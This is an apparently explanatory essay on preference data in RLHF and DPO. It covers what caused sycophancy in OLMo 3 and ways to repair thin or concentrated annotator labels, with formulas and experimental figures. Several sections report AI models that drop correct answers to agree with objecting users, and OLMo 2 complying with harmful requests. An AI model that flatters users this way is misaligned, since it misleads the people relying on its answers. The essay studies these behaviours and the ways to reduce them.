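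Reading the preference dataset, Dolci, didn't reveal the cause. Only 11 of its 260,000 comparisons involved a user correcting a fact, and in all 11, both responses did what the user wanted. An AI judge found that 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones agreed with the user's position. When just one of the two responses endorsed a false premise, that response was chosen only 10.6% of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) attributes sycophancy to labels that favour agreement, a bias that optimization then amplifies. That may happen elsewhere, but Dolci's labels don't favour agreement.

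Blank and colleagues then ranked the comparisons with Xiao and Aranguri's method and removed up to 60,000 of them. Sycophancy didn't fall, although removing 30,000 had eliminated most of the harmful compliance in OLMo 2. They also used another method to pick the 25,000 comparisons expected to increase sycophancy most. Training on these produced at most three points more sycophancy than training on a random 25,000. The same selection method had worked on an older dataset, so the method wasn't simply broken.

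The cause was the models that wrote the responses. In 125,000 of the comparisons, the chosen response came from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one from a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. In the same test, the large model changed 13.6% of its correct answers and the small one 0.6%. DPO increases whatever distinguishes chosen responses from rejected ones, apparently including traces of this difference that no reader would notice. Training on these comparisons alone raised OLMo's rate to 38.1% according to the paper's full results (its text gives 35%), well above the rate of either model. With all the labels reversed, the rate was 0.6%.

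Across 15 pairs of models, the log ratio of the two models' rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained model's sycophancy. The pattern also held for Tülu 3 8B. DPO on its original data lowered its sycophancy rate from 11.4% to 7.0%, but DPO on the same prompts with responses from the two Qwen models raised it to 27.0%.

The amount of data mattered more than the choice of comparisons:

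| Random comparisons between the two Qwen models | Correct answers changed |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |

From these figures, Blank and colleagues conclude that a developer could remove over 70% of Dolci without affecting sycophancy. This is true only if the remaining 75,000 comparisons are all between the two Qwen models. A random removal of the same size would leave about 36,000 Qwen comparisons, which on their own would produce a rate of roughly 23%. Removing the half of Dolci that contains the Qwen comparisons does reduce sycophancy. The other half, which GPT judged, produced a rate of 21.1%, undoing more than half of the increase.

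Reversing the labels lowered the model's accuracy on the full set of questions from 57.7% to 39.3%, so it is not a fix. Part of the drop is a measurement error, because a fifth of the model's answers were too wordy for the program to find the chosen option. Accuracy on the remaining answers was still only about 50%.

DPO made OLMo 3 more sycophantic only when the user objected without suggesting another answer. When the user named a particular wrong answer, the model gave in 97.5% of the time before DPO and 96.7% afterwards. All the trained models had seven or eight billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

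### Agreement in human labels

Human preference data could also contain a cause of sycophancy that is spread across many examples. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a preference for agreeable responses in HH-RLHF and LMArena, though much of it was reasonable. When the user made a valid factual claim, the more agreeable response had an advantage of about 14 points in both datasets. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the advantage in HH-RLHF was only 3.4 points.

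Thousands of correct labels of this kind could still teach a model that agreeing with users is rewarded, and the model might then agree with users who are wrong. If so, deleting mistaken labels would leave most of the cause in place. This is still a hypothesis, because the researchers examined the labels but did not train a model on them.

The researchers did use training to test another possible cause, the written instructions that an AI judge follows when it scores answers. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness, one set of instructions emphasized the value and another emphasized its opposite. The instructions for supportiveness told the judge to reward responses that "validate their views". After reinforcement learning with a small Llama model, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the first kind of instructions and 36.9% with the second, and it was higher with the first kind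 for all 20 values. The researchers had picked these values because they were likely to have this effect, and 20 random values had effects in both directions. Still, a few words in a judge's instructions can alter every label it gives, and the problem is then not confined to a subset of labels that could be deleted.

### Telling concentrated causes from diffuse ones

A cause is concentrated if a small, identifiable set of examples produces most of the behaviour, and diffuse if many examples each contribute a little. The difference determines what filtering can achieve.

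Suppose each example pushes the model towards or away from the behaviour, with an average push of $\mu$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Let $r$ be the correlation between a method's scores and the true pushes. If both follow a bell curve, removing the top-ranked fraction $f$ of the data takes away this share of the total push:

$$f+r\,\frac{\sigma}{\mu}\,\varphi(z_f)$$

Here $\varphi(z_f)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at the cutoff, about 0.18 when $f$ is 10%. Random removal takes away only $f$, so the second term is the benefit of ranking.

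If all the examples push in the same direction by similar amounts, say with $\sigma/\mu=0.5$, removing the top-ranked 10% takes away just 19% of the push even when the ranking is perfect, and 14% when $r=0.5$. The behaviour may then hardly change, because its strength often levels off as data accumulate. In Blank and colleagues' experiment, cutting the data from 100,000 comparisons to 75,000 lowered sycophancy by only two points.

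Filtering works much better when the examples conflict, because the average push is then small compared with the individual pushes. With $\sigma/\mu=5$ and the same mediocre ranking, removing 10% of the data removes 54% of the net push. This may be why filtering worked in OLMo 2, where some comparisons rewarded complying with harmful requests and others rewarded refusing.

The bell curve doesn't fit the most concentrated cases. If 1% of the examples produce the entire effect, removing the top 10% of a good ranking can eliminate it, while removing 10% at random takes away only a tenth of it.

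An investigator can't observe the pushes directly, but several tests give different results for the two kinds of cause:

| Test | Concentrated cause | Diffuse cause |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the flagged examples | The behaviour falls much more than after random removal | It falls about as much as after random removal |
| Add the flagged examples to data that don't produce the behaviour | The behaviour appears | Random examples from the same source work almost as well |
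| Train on an unrelated part of the data | The behaviour is absent | It appears anyway |
| Train on random samples of increasing size | The behaviour depends on whether particular examples are included | It grows steadily and then levels off |
| Read the flagged examples | They share a topic, phrase, annotator or source | They look ordinary |

When removing the suspected examples and retraining doesn't change the behaviour, the ranking may have missed a concentrated cause, as in Nautiyal's experiment, or the model may have generalized from the remaining data, as Gemini did about dates. The cause may also lie outside the preference data. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) reports that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together. An investigator should therefore call a cause diffuse only after adding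 or replacing examples as well as removing them.

The cause of OLMo 3's sycophancy was spread over 125,000 comparisons, but it came largely from one decision about which two models would write the responses. When the flagged comparisons look ordinary and removing them has no effect, the investigator should look for choices that affected all of the data, such as the response models, the judge and its instructions. Changing one of these choices while keeping the prompts the same directly tests whether it is the cause.

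## Repairing thin coverage and concentrated labels

Once retraining has confirmed that a few labels caused a behaviour, the developer can repair the data. The condolence topic has twelve comparisons, eight of them from one person, so the most direct repair is to collect more comparisons.

### How many comparisons are enough

Suppose the religious reply wins a share $p$ of $n$ independent comparisons. The standard error of the score gap is then $1/\sqrt{np(1-p)}$, the same formula as before in terms of shares, so the number of comparisons needed for a given standard error is

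$$n=\frac{1}{\text{SE}^2\,p(1-p)}$$

A standard error of 0.2 in the log-odds of a win takes 100 comparisons if annotators split evenly and about 156 if they split 80 to 20. The 95% interval for the win rate is then 40% to 60% for the even split and 73% to 86% for the 80 to 20 split.

These figures assume that every comparison comes from a different person. If two labels from the same person on this topic have a correlation of 0.3, the equivalent of 100 independent labels takes:

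| People | Labels from each | Total labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 60 | 2.3 | 140 |
| 40 | 7 | 280 |
| 31 | 70 | 2,170 |
| 30 or fewer | – | No number is enough |

Going from 31 annotators to 40 saves 1,890 labels, so recruiting another annotator for a topic with thin coverage usually makes more sense than giving the current ones more work.

The target also depends on $\beta$, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. At $\beta=0.5$, a standard error of 0.2 leaves the odds of a religious condolence uncertain by a factor of about 2.2 in either direction. At $\beta=0.1$, the same standard error gives a factor of 50. Reducing that to 2.2 would take a standard error of 0.04, which requires 2,500 comparisons.

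Only comparisons between a religious reply and a secular one show which kind annotators prefer. If the model that writes the candidates mentions faith once in a thousand replies, annotators would have to label about 50,000 comparisons to get 100 of these. Asking the model for varied candidates before labelling starts would require far fewer labels.

Collecting 100 comparisons for every cell of an audit table is usually too expensive. A table with 840 combinations of task, language and behaviour would need 84,000 comparisons, which would cost $84,000 to $840,000 at one to ten dollars per label. Many cells don't need that many, because labels on other topics already lead to sensible behaviour there. The money should go first to cells where people disagree, where a mistake does harm, or where leaving out one annotator changes the result.

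### Searching for data where the reward model fails

A developer can partly automate the choice of which comparisons to examine next by using the reward model's errors. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Skywork-Reward-V2* with 40 million comparisons gathered from more than 40 public sources.

Annotators first checked a small set of comparisons. The researchers then trained a reward model, tested it on the human-checked set, and searched the unchecked pool for comparisons similar to the ones it had found difficult. They repeated this cycle eight times. If $p$ is the probability the reward model gives to the human-checked label, the number of similar comparisons to retrieve is

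$$k=\begin{cases}8 & \text{if } p\le 0.5\\ \lceil 8(1-p)\rceil & \text{if } p>0.5\end{cases}$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. A comparison the reward model gets wrong brings in eight others. One it gets right with a probability of 0.6 brings in four, and one it gets right with a probability of 0.9 brings in one. A group of language models labels the new comparisons, with similar human-checked ones in the prompt as examples.

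The resulting reward model, with eight billion parameters, averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which has 70 billion. More data alone did not produce a similar gain. When Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the popular open preference datasets together, it scored 68.9, slightly below the 69.4 from the best single dataset.

The human labelling effort was modest by industry standards. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, which suggests a total of roughly 80,000 to 120,000. Each label cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70, which is less than developers usually pay, partly because some of the paper's authors labelled data for free.

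The method is much less suited to contested topics with few labels. Annotators started with comparisons that had an objective answer and little controversy, and discarded those they could not decide. More than 95% of the data is in English. The search can only find weaknesses that show up in the human-checked set, so if that set has no condolence messages, it will not look for more of them.

Retrieval could also make one person's taste more influential. Suppose an annotator gives an eccentric label and the reward model disagrees with it. The rule treats the disagreement as an error and retrieves eight similar comparisons. The language models then label those comparisons, using the eccentric label as an example.

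Later in the project, a reward model trained only on human-checked labels helped decide which of tens of millions of other labels to keep or reverse. People who reviewed samples agreed with 86% of the labels kept and 92% of the reversals. But the judgement of fewer than 20 people now affects a dataset of 26 million comparisons, which readers cannot tell from the dataset's size.

### Collecting new responses during training

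If an existing pool lacks a contrast, a developer can sample fresh pairs of responses from the model being trained, have someone label them, update the model and repeat. Researchers call this on-policy collection. Offline training uses a fixed set of responses from the initial model instead.

The advantage, according to Kim and colleagues, is that coverage improves as the model does. After a first round of training, the model is closer to the ideal one, so its responses resemble the ideal model's responses more. Labels on them are therefore more informative, and the next update is more accurate. Let $C$ measure how poorly the initial model's responses cover the ideal model's, $R$ limit how far apart the two models can be, and $\varepsilon$ be the error the developer will accept. Leaving out constants and some logarithmic terms, the number of comparisons needed is

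$$n_{\text{offline}}\sim\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad\qquad n_{\text{on-policy}}\sim\max\Big(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\;C\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\Big)$$

With $C=100$, $R=3$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, these come to 10,000 and 900. Poor coverage multiplies the data needed for every gain in precision offline, whereas on-policy it mainly increases the data needed to get started.

The theory still requires batches of at least about $C$ comparisons, because the first batch comes from the initial model. If that model almost never writes a religious condolence, a small first batch won't contain one, and training on that batch won't teach the model to write more of them in the second.

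Kim and colleagues also describe a way to collect data so that the number of comparisons needed no longer depends on $C$. In each of two rounds, half the responses come from the current model and half from a fixed mixture, which they choose before training to minimise the largest uncertainty in any prediction. But this requires a separate calculation for every possible prompt, so for now it is more of a guide to what good data would look like than a practical way to collect it.

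In the main experiment, Llama 3 8B was trained with DPO and scored by how often a judge preferred its answers to GPT-4 Turbo's, after correcting for length. This win rate was 32.0% before training and 41.3% after three passes over a fixed set of comparisons. With on-policy collection, it was 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% after the first, second and third rounds. Some of the advantage of on-policy collection may come from the extra labels, since each round added new ones.

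A reward model supplied all of those labels, so new ones were cheap. On-policy collection improves the coverage of responses but not of people, and the theory assumes that the labels are right on average. If they aren't, the model converges on the judge's preferences. Human annotators' labels arrive in weekly batches, so a developer using them could probably manage a few rounds. Kim and colleagues' analysis suggests collecting the most labels in the early rounds, when coverage is poor, and in a final round for precision.

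### Limiting any one annotator

A developer with no budget left for new labels can reduce the influence of the most active annotator. In the condolence topic, capping each person at three labels leaves five wins for the religious reply and two for the secular one. If everyone has equal weight instead, three people favour the religious reply and two favour the secular one.

| Rule | Religious–secular | Gap | Effective number of annotators | Religious messages at β = 0.5 |
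|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 10–2 | 1.61 | 2.1 | 20% |
| At most three labels each | 5–2 | 0.92 | 3.8 | 5.9% |
| Equal weight per person | 3–2 | 0.41 | 5 | 2.2% |

The last column assumes, as before, that the reference model writes one religious message for every hundred secular ones.

The limit should be stricter the more people repeat themselves. By the earlier formula, the eight condolence labels from one person count as 8 independent labels if the correlation between them is 0, 2.6 if it is 0.3, and 1 if it is 1. A cap of three is about right for a moderate correlation, and equal weight per person is right only if someone's later labels add nothing to their first. The developer can also give all eight labels a weight of 3/8 each instead of deleting five of them. This produces the same gap and keeps all eight prompts in the data.

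Limits reduce distortion but don't add information. With equal weights, the standard error is 0.91, more than twice the gap, so the remaining data provide almost no evidence about which reply people prefer. The reference model and labels on other topics will therefore largely determine what the chatbot writes. Its replies may well be better than ones based on one person's taste, but they aren't evidence of what bereaved people want.

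The developer has to apply the limit on labels per person within each topic. In the earlier inheritance law example, 400 annotators gave 250 labels each, so an overall limit of 250 per person would change nothing, even though two people gave 48 of the 50 labels on inheritance law.

A cap would be a mistake in that example, because the two people had worked in the field. A cap of three would leave eight labels, two of them from people with no known expertise. When a question has a correct answer, one specialist who is right 95% of the time is more reliable than a majority of five laypeople who are each right 60% of the time, since that majority is right only 68% of the time. In the MultiNLI dataset, removing the most prolific worker's examples made the model worse. For questions of this kind, the developer should keep the specialist's labels and have a second specialist check a sample. Caps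 make more sense for matters of taste and values, where knowing more about a subject doesn't justify giving one person more influence.

All these repairs require a record of who gave each label. NVIDIA first published HelpSteer2 with only the average of each response's ratings and later added the individual annotations. Xu and colleagues want other developers to release individual annotations too.

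### Annotators who exaggerate

Capping the number of labels per annotator doesn't limit how much one annotator can change the result. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied annotators who misreport their preferences to get the model they want. Everyone in their setting gives the same number of labels, yet they prove that one such annotator can make an existing method, which maximises the annotators' average benefit, perform almost arbitrarily badly. The annotator does this by claiming a strong preference about a feature that nobody, including the annotator, cares about.

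One remedy is to estimate each annotator's preferences separately and take the median weight on each feature. Suppose five annotators' estimated weights on religious language are 8, 0.4, 0.2, −0.3 and −0.5. The mean is 1.56 and the median is 0.2. If the first annotator exaggerates and the 8 becomes 80, the mean rises to about 16 but the median is still 0.2. The full method also allows for the uncertainty in each estimate.

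A method is strategyproof if no annotator can ever gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ annotators, any strategyproof method can achieve as little as $1/k$ of the best possible average benefit in the worst case. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, which implies that such a method must either always follow one fixed person or always choose between the same two options.

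The median avoids this result by being only approximately strategyproof, and by assuming that a model can adjust each feature independently of the others. Its error is of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}+\kappa\,k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $n$ is the number of labels from each person, and $\kappa$ is larger when a person's labels cover the features poorly. The first term calls for many annotators. The second gets worse as annotators are added unless each of them gives many more labels. Four of the five condolence annotators gave one label each, from which nobody could estimate a preference, so the median protects large datasets much better than thin topics.

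### Giving neglected groups more weight

Limits on individual annotators don't help a group that has few members in the pool and therefore supplied few labels. The simplest correction comes from opinion polling. Xu and colleagues recommend deciding which population the annotators should represent, recruiting to fill a quota for each group, and then using weights to correct any remaining imbalance.

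Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, instead choose the weights during training. Ordinary DPO minimises the average loss over all comparisons. Their method minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest:

$$\min_\pi\;\max_{g}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi;D_g)$$

Here $D_g$ contains the comparisons from group $g$. In practice, every group has a weight. After each step, the algorithm multiplies that weight by $e^{\eta\,\text{loss}}$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and rescales the weights to add up to one. A group that the model keeps fitting badly therefore gains more and more weight. For example, if two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.69 and 0.40, then with $\eta=1$ their new weights are 57% and 43%.

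Ramesh and colleagues tested this on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using Google's Gemma 2B and a variant of DPO with a squared loss. The chosen response was the most common answer in a country, and the rejected one was another answer picked at random. Compared with ordinary training, the method lowered the loss and raised the accuracy for the worst-off country over five runs.

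Only the second and fifth of the five countries gained weight. If the numbering follows the order in the paper, they are Egypt and Japan, and Japan had the most data. Weighting countries by the inverse of how much data they had would then have reduced Japan's weight, even though the model was doing badly on it.

This experiment is easier than the problem most developers face because the prompt includes the country, so the model can learn a different answer for each one without having to choose between them. The data also leave out disagreement within a country, since only the most common answer can be marked as preferred. Ramesh and colleagues note that focusing on the worst group can lower average performance, and that the method offers little benefit when groups are similar in size and difficulty.

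MaxMin-RLHF addresses the case where one model has to serve everybody and nobody has recorded the groups. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, start with several reward models and assign each annotator to the one that best predicts that person's labels. They retrain each reward model on its own annotators and repeat until the assignments settle. The language model then solves

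$$\max_\pi\;\min_u\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big]$$

where $r_u$ is the reward model for group $u$. At each step, training raises the reward of the group that is currently worst off.

They first showed what a single reward model does to a minority. GPT-4 played the annotators, following written descriptions of two different tastes.

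| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the damage has occurred by the time the ratio reaches 2:1. At 10:1, the reward model predicts the minority's choices less accurately than chance.

Across three pairs of tastes, MaxMin-RLHF produced answers that beat the original model's 57% of the time by the minority's standards, compared with 45% for a model trained with a single reward model on 10:1 data. This comparison overstates the method's advantage, though, because Chakraborty and colleagues appear to have trained its reward models on equal amounts of data from each group. With a single reward model trained on equal amounts, the figure was 53%, so the like-for-like gain is about four points, measured on only 50 prompts. The method sorted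 all the simulated annotators into the right groups, but real people's tastes are unlikely to divide so neatly.

Both methods can also prioritize the wrong group. If a group's members are evenly divided, the loss on their labels can't fall below 0.69 however good the model is, whereas the loss for a group that agrees nine times in ten can fall to 0.33. A method that selects groups only by highest loss will keep adding weight to the divided group even after the model has learned all it can from that group's labels.

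### When reweighting makes concentration worse

Now suppose a developer notices that condolences have only twelve comparisons beside 10,000 on other topics, and gives each of the twelve a weight of 100. The effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted comparisons that would give the same precision, is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{(12\cdot 100+10{,}000)^2}{12\cdot 100^2+10{,}000}\approx 965$$

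Without the weights, the effective sample size was 10,012. Weighting more than triples the standard error of anything the model estimates from the whole dataset, such as how much people like long answers.

The weights give the condolence labels more influence but add no new evidence. The twelve labels still come from an effective 2.1 people, and training now counts them as 1,200. Under the earlier formula for topics that share parameters, a tight link to other topics held the condolence gap at −0.75 before weighting, and removing the dominant annotator moved it by only 0.19. With the weights, the gap is +1.38, and removing that annotator moves it by 1.52, eight times as much.

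Mild weights are much safer. If a group makes up 20% of the population but only 10 of 100 annotators, weighting its labels to correct the imbalance reduces the effective sample size from 100 to 90. Before raising a topic's weight, a developer should count the people who labelled it and limit each person's share. If only a handful of people did, the developer should recruit more annotators first.

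Another, more cautious form of robustness protects against errors in the labels themselves. *TPO* (2026) allows for differences between training and use in the preference labels, the mix of prompts and the group weights, and trains for the worst case within set limits. This keeps the gap between two responses bounded, whereas in ordinary DPO it can grow without limit when every annotator agrees. That would help with a topic where twelve out of twelve labels favour the same reply.

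### Modelling annotators separately

The repairs so far end with one set of scores for everybody. A developer can instead keep a separate estimate for each annotator, so that eight labels from one person mainly change the predictions for that person. The difficulty is that most people give too few labels. A sensible estimate combines a person's own labels with the average for the whole population. If people's score gaps vary around that average with a standard deviation of $s$, the person's own labels should get a weight of about

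$$\frac{n\,p(1-p)}{n\,p(1-p)+1/s^2}$$

With $s=1$ and a topic on which people split evenly, an annotator's own labels get a weight of 20% if there is one and 67% if there are eight. The estimate for the annotator with eight condolence labels would therefore depend mostly on their own labels, while the estimates for the other four would stay close to the average. The labels also have to concern the same contrast, and PRISM's participants, for example, would usually have given at most one label on any particular contrast.

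Grouping people into clusters, as in MaxMin-RLHF, takes fewer labels per person, but it relies on people who agree on some topics also agreeing on others.

Even perfect knowledge of each person's preferences leaves open what a shared model should do. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, give one way of stating the options. They assume that person $n$'s preferences are a list of weights $\theta_n$ on features of responses. A model's effects on people can then be summarised by one vector $\psi$, its impact, which records how much of each feature the model delivers compared with choosing between two responses at random. The benefit to person $n$ is $\theta_n^\top\psi$. A developer could, for example, solve

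$$\max_{\psi}\;\sum_n w_n\,\theta_n^\top\psi\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\theta_n^\top\psi\ge -h\ \text{ for every } n$$

which maximises the weighted total benefit, with $w_n$ as each person's weight, while making nobody worse off than random choice by more than $h$. The possible impacts form a convex set, so this is a standard problem that computers solve easily. Protecting the worst-off person, the aim of MaxMin-RLHF, is a special case.

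This rule requires comparing how strongly different people feel. Ordinary comparisons don't record that, and people may exaggerate it. Wojtowicz and colleagues also analyse rules that ignore strength. One holds a vote on each prompt, and another, called random dictatorship, follows the preferences of one randomly chosen person. Under both, nobody gains by misreporting their preferences. If three of the five condolence annotators prefer religious messages, a majority vote makes every message religious, while random dictatorship makes 60% of them religious in expectation.

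A chatbot that adapts to each user avoids some of these choices. It could write a religious condolence for one person and a secular one for another, or ask which they want. But it has no labels from a new user, so the default still matters. Personalisation also does not settle questions where the answer affects other people, such as whether to help with a dangerous request.

### Replacing labels with written principles

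The last repair uses no human preference labels on the thin topic. A developer writes a rule, such as "mention religion in a condolence message only if the user has done so", and an AI judge applies it to pairs of responses. The rule covers every condolence prompt, including those no annotator has seen. Anyone can read it and object to it, which is hardly possible with eight labels scattered through a dataset. The AI labels cost less than a cent each.

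The rule doesn't remove the concentration of influence. It moves the decision to whoever wrote the rule and to the model that interprets it.

Liu and colleagues provide some evidence on how well the judges do. They had different kinds of labellers judge their human-checked comparisons again and measured how well the new labels agreed with the original ones.

| Labeller | Objective comparisons | Subjective comparisons |
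|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-checked examples | 93% | 84% |

Language models alone scored not far above the 50% expected from guessing on subjective comparisons, where a developer would most want a substitute for missing labels. Agreement is much higher in the last row, partly because the examples came from the same small group of annotators whose labels the models had to match, so the models learned to imitate them.

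Training results show a similar difference. After eight cycles, reward models scored between 74 and 75 when language models and a reward model had filtered their training data without human guidance. With human guidance and corrected labels, the score was 83. Most of the project used models from 2024 and 2025 as judges, and newer ones may do better. A stronger judge would follow a clear rule more reliably, but it would still lack information about a community's preferences if nobody had collected it.

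Written guidance also improved the human labels. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels raised the reward model's score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had a task description and judging guidelines, and 3.2 points when they followed the full procedure, which included using search engines and language models to check facts.

Language models drafted a separate guideline for each comparison, and annotators corrected the ones in the human-checked set. Annotators then applied the guideline instead of their own preference. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes labels more consistent but may miss minority preferences. Some of what looks like human preference in the final data also probably began as a language model's description of what a good answer should contain.

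Small differences in wording also matter, as the earlier experiment on judges' instructions and sycophancy showed. When a rule doesn't cover a case, the judge has to rely on habits from its own training. For example, the rule about condolences doesn't settle what to do if the user mentions that the funeral is in a church.

A developer can find such gaps by giving the same rule to judges from different model families and looking at the comparisons they disagree on. Rewriting the rule may resolve some of these disagreements, and people can label the rest. Judges that agree may share a bias, so people should also label a random sample. If a judge matches 90 of 100 such labels, its true agreement rate is probably between 84% and 96%. The labels should come from many people, because labels from one annotator would only show that the judge shares that person's taste.
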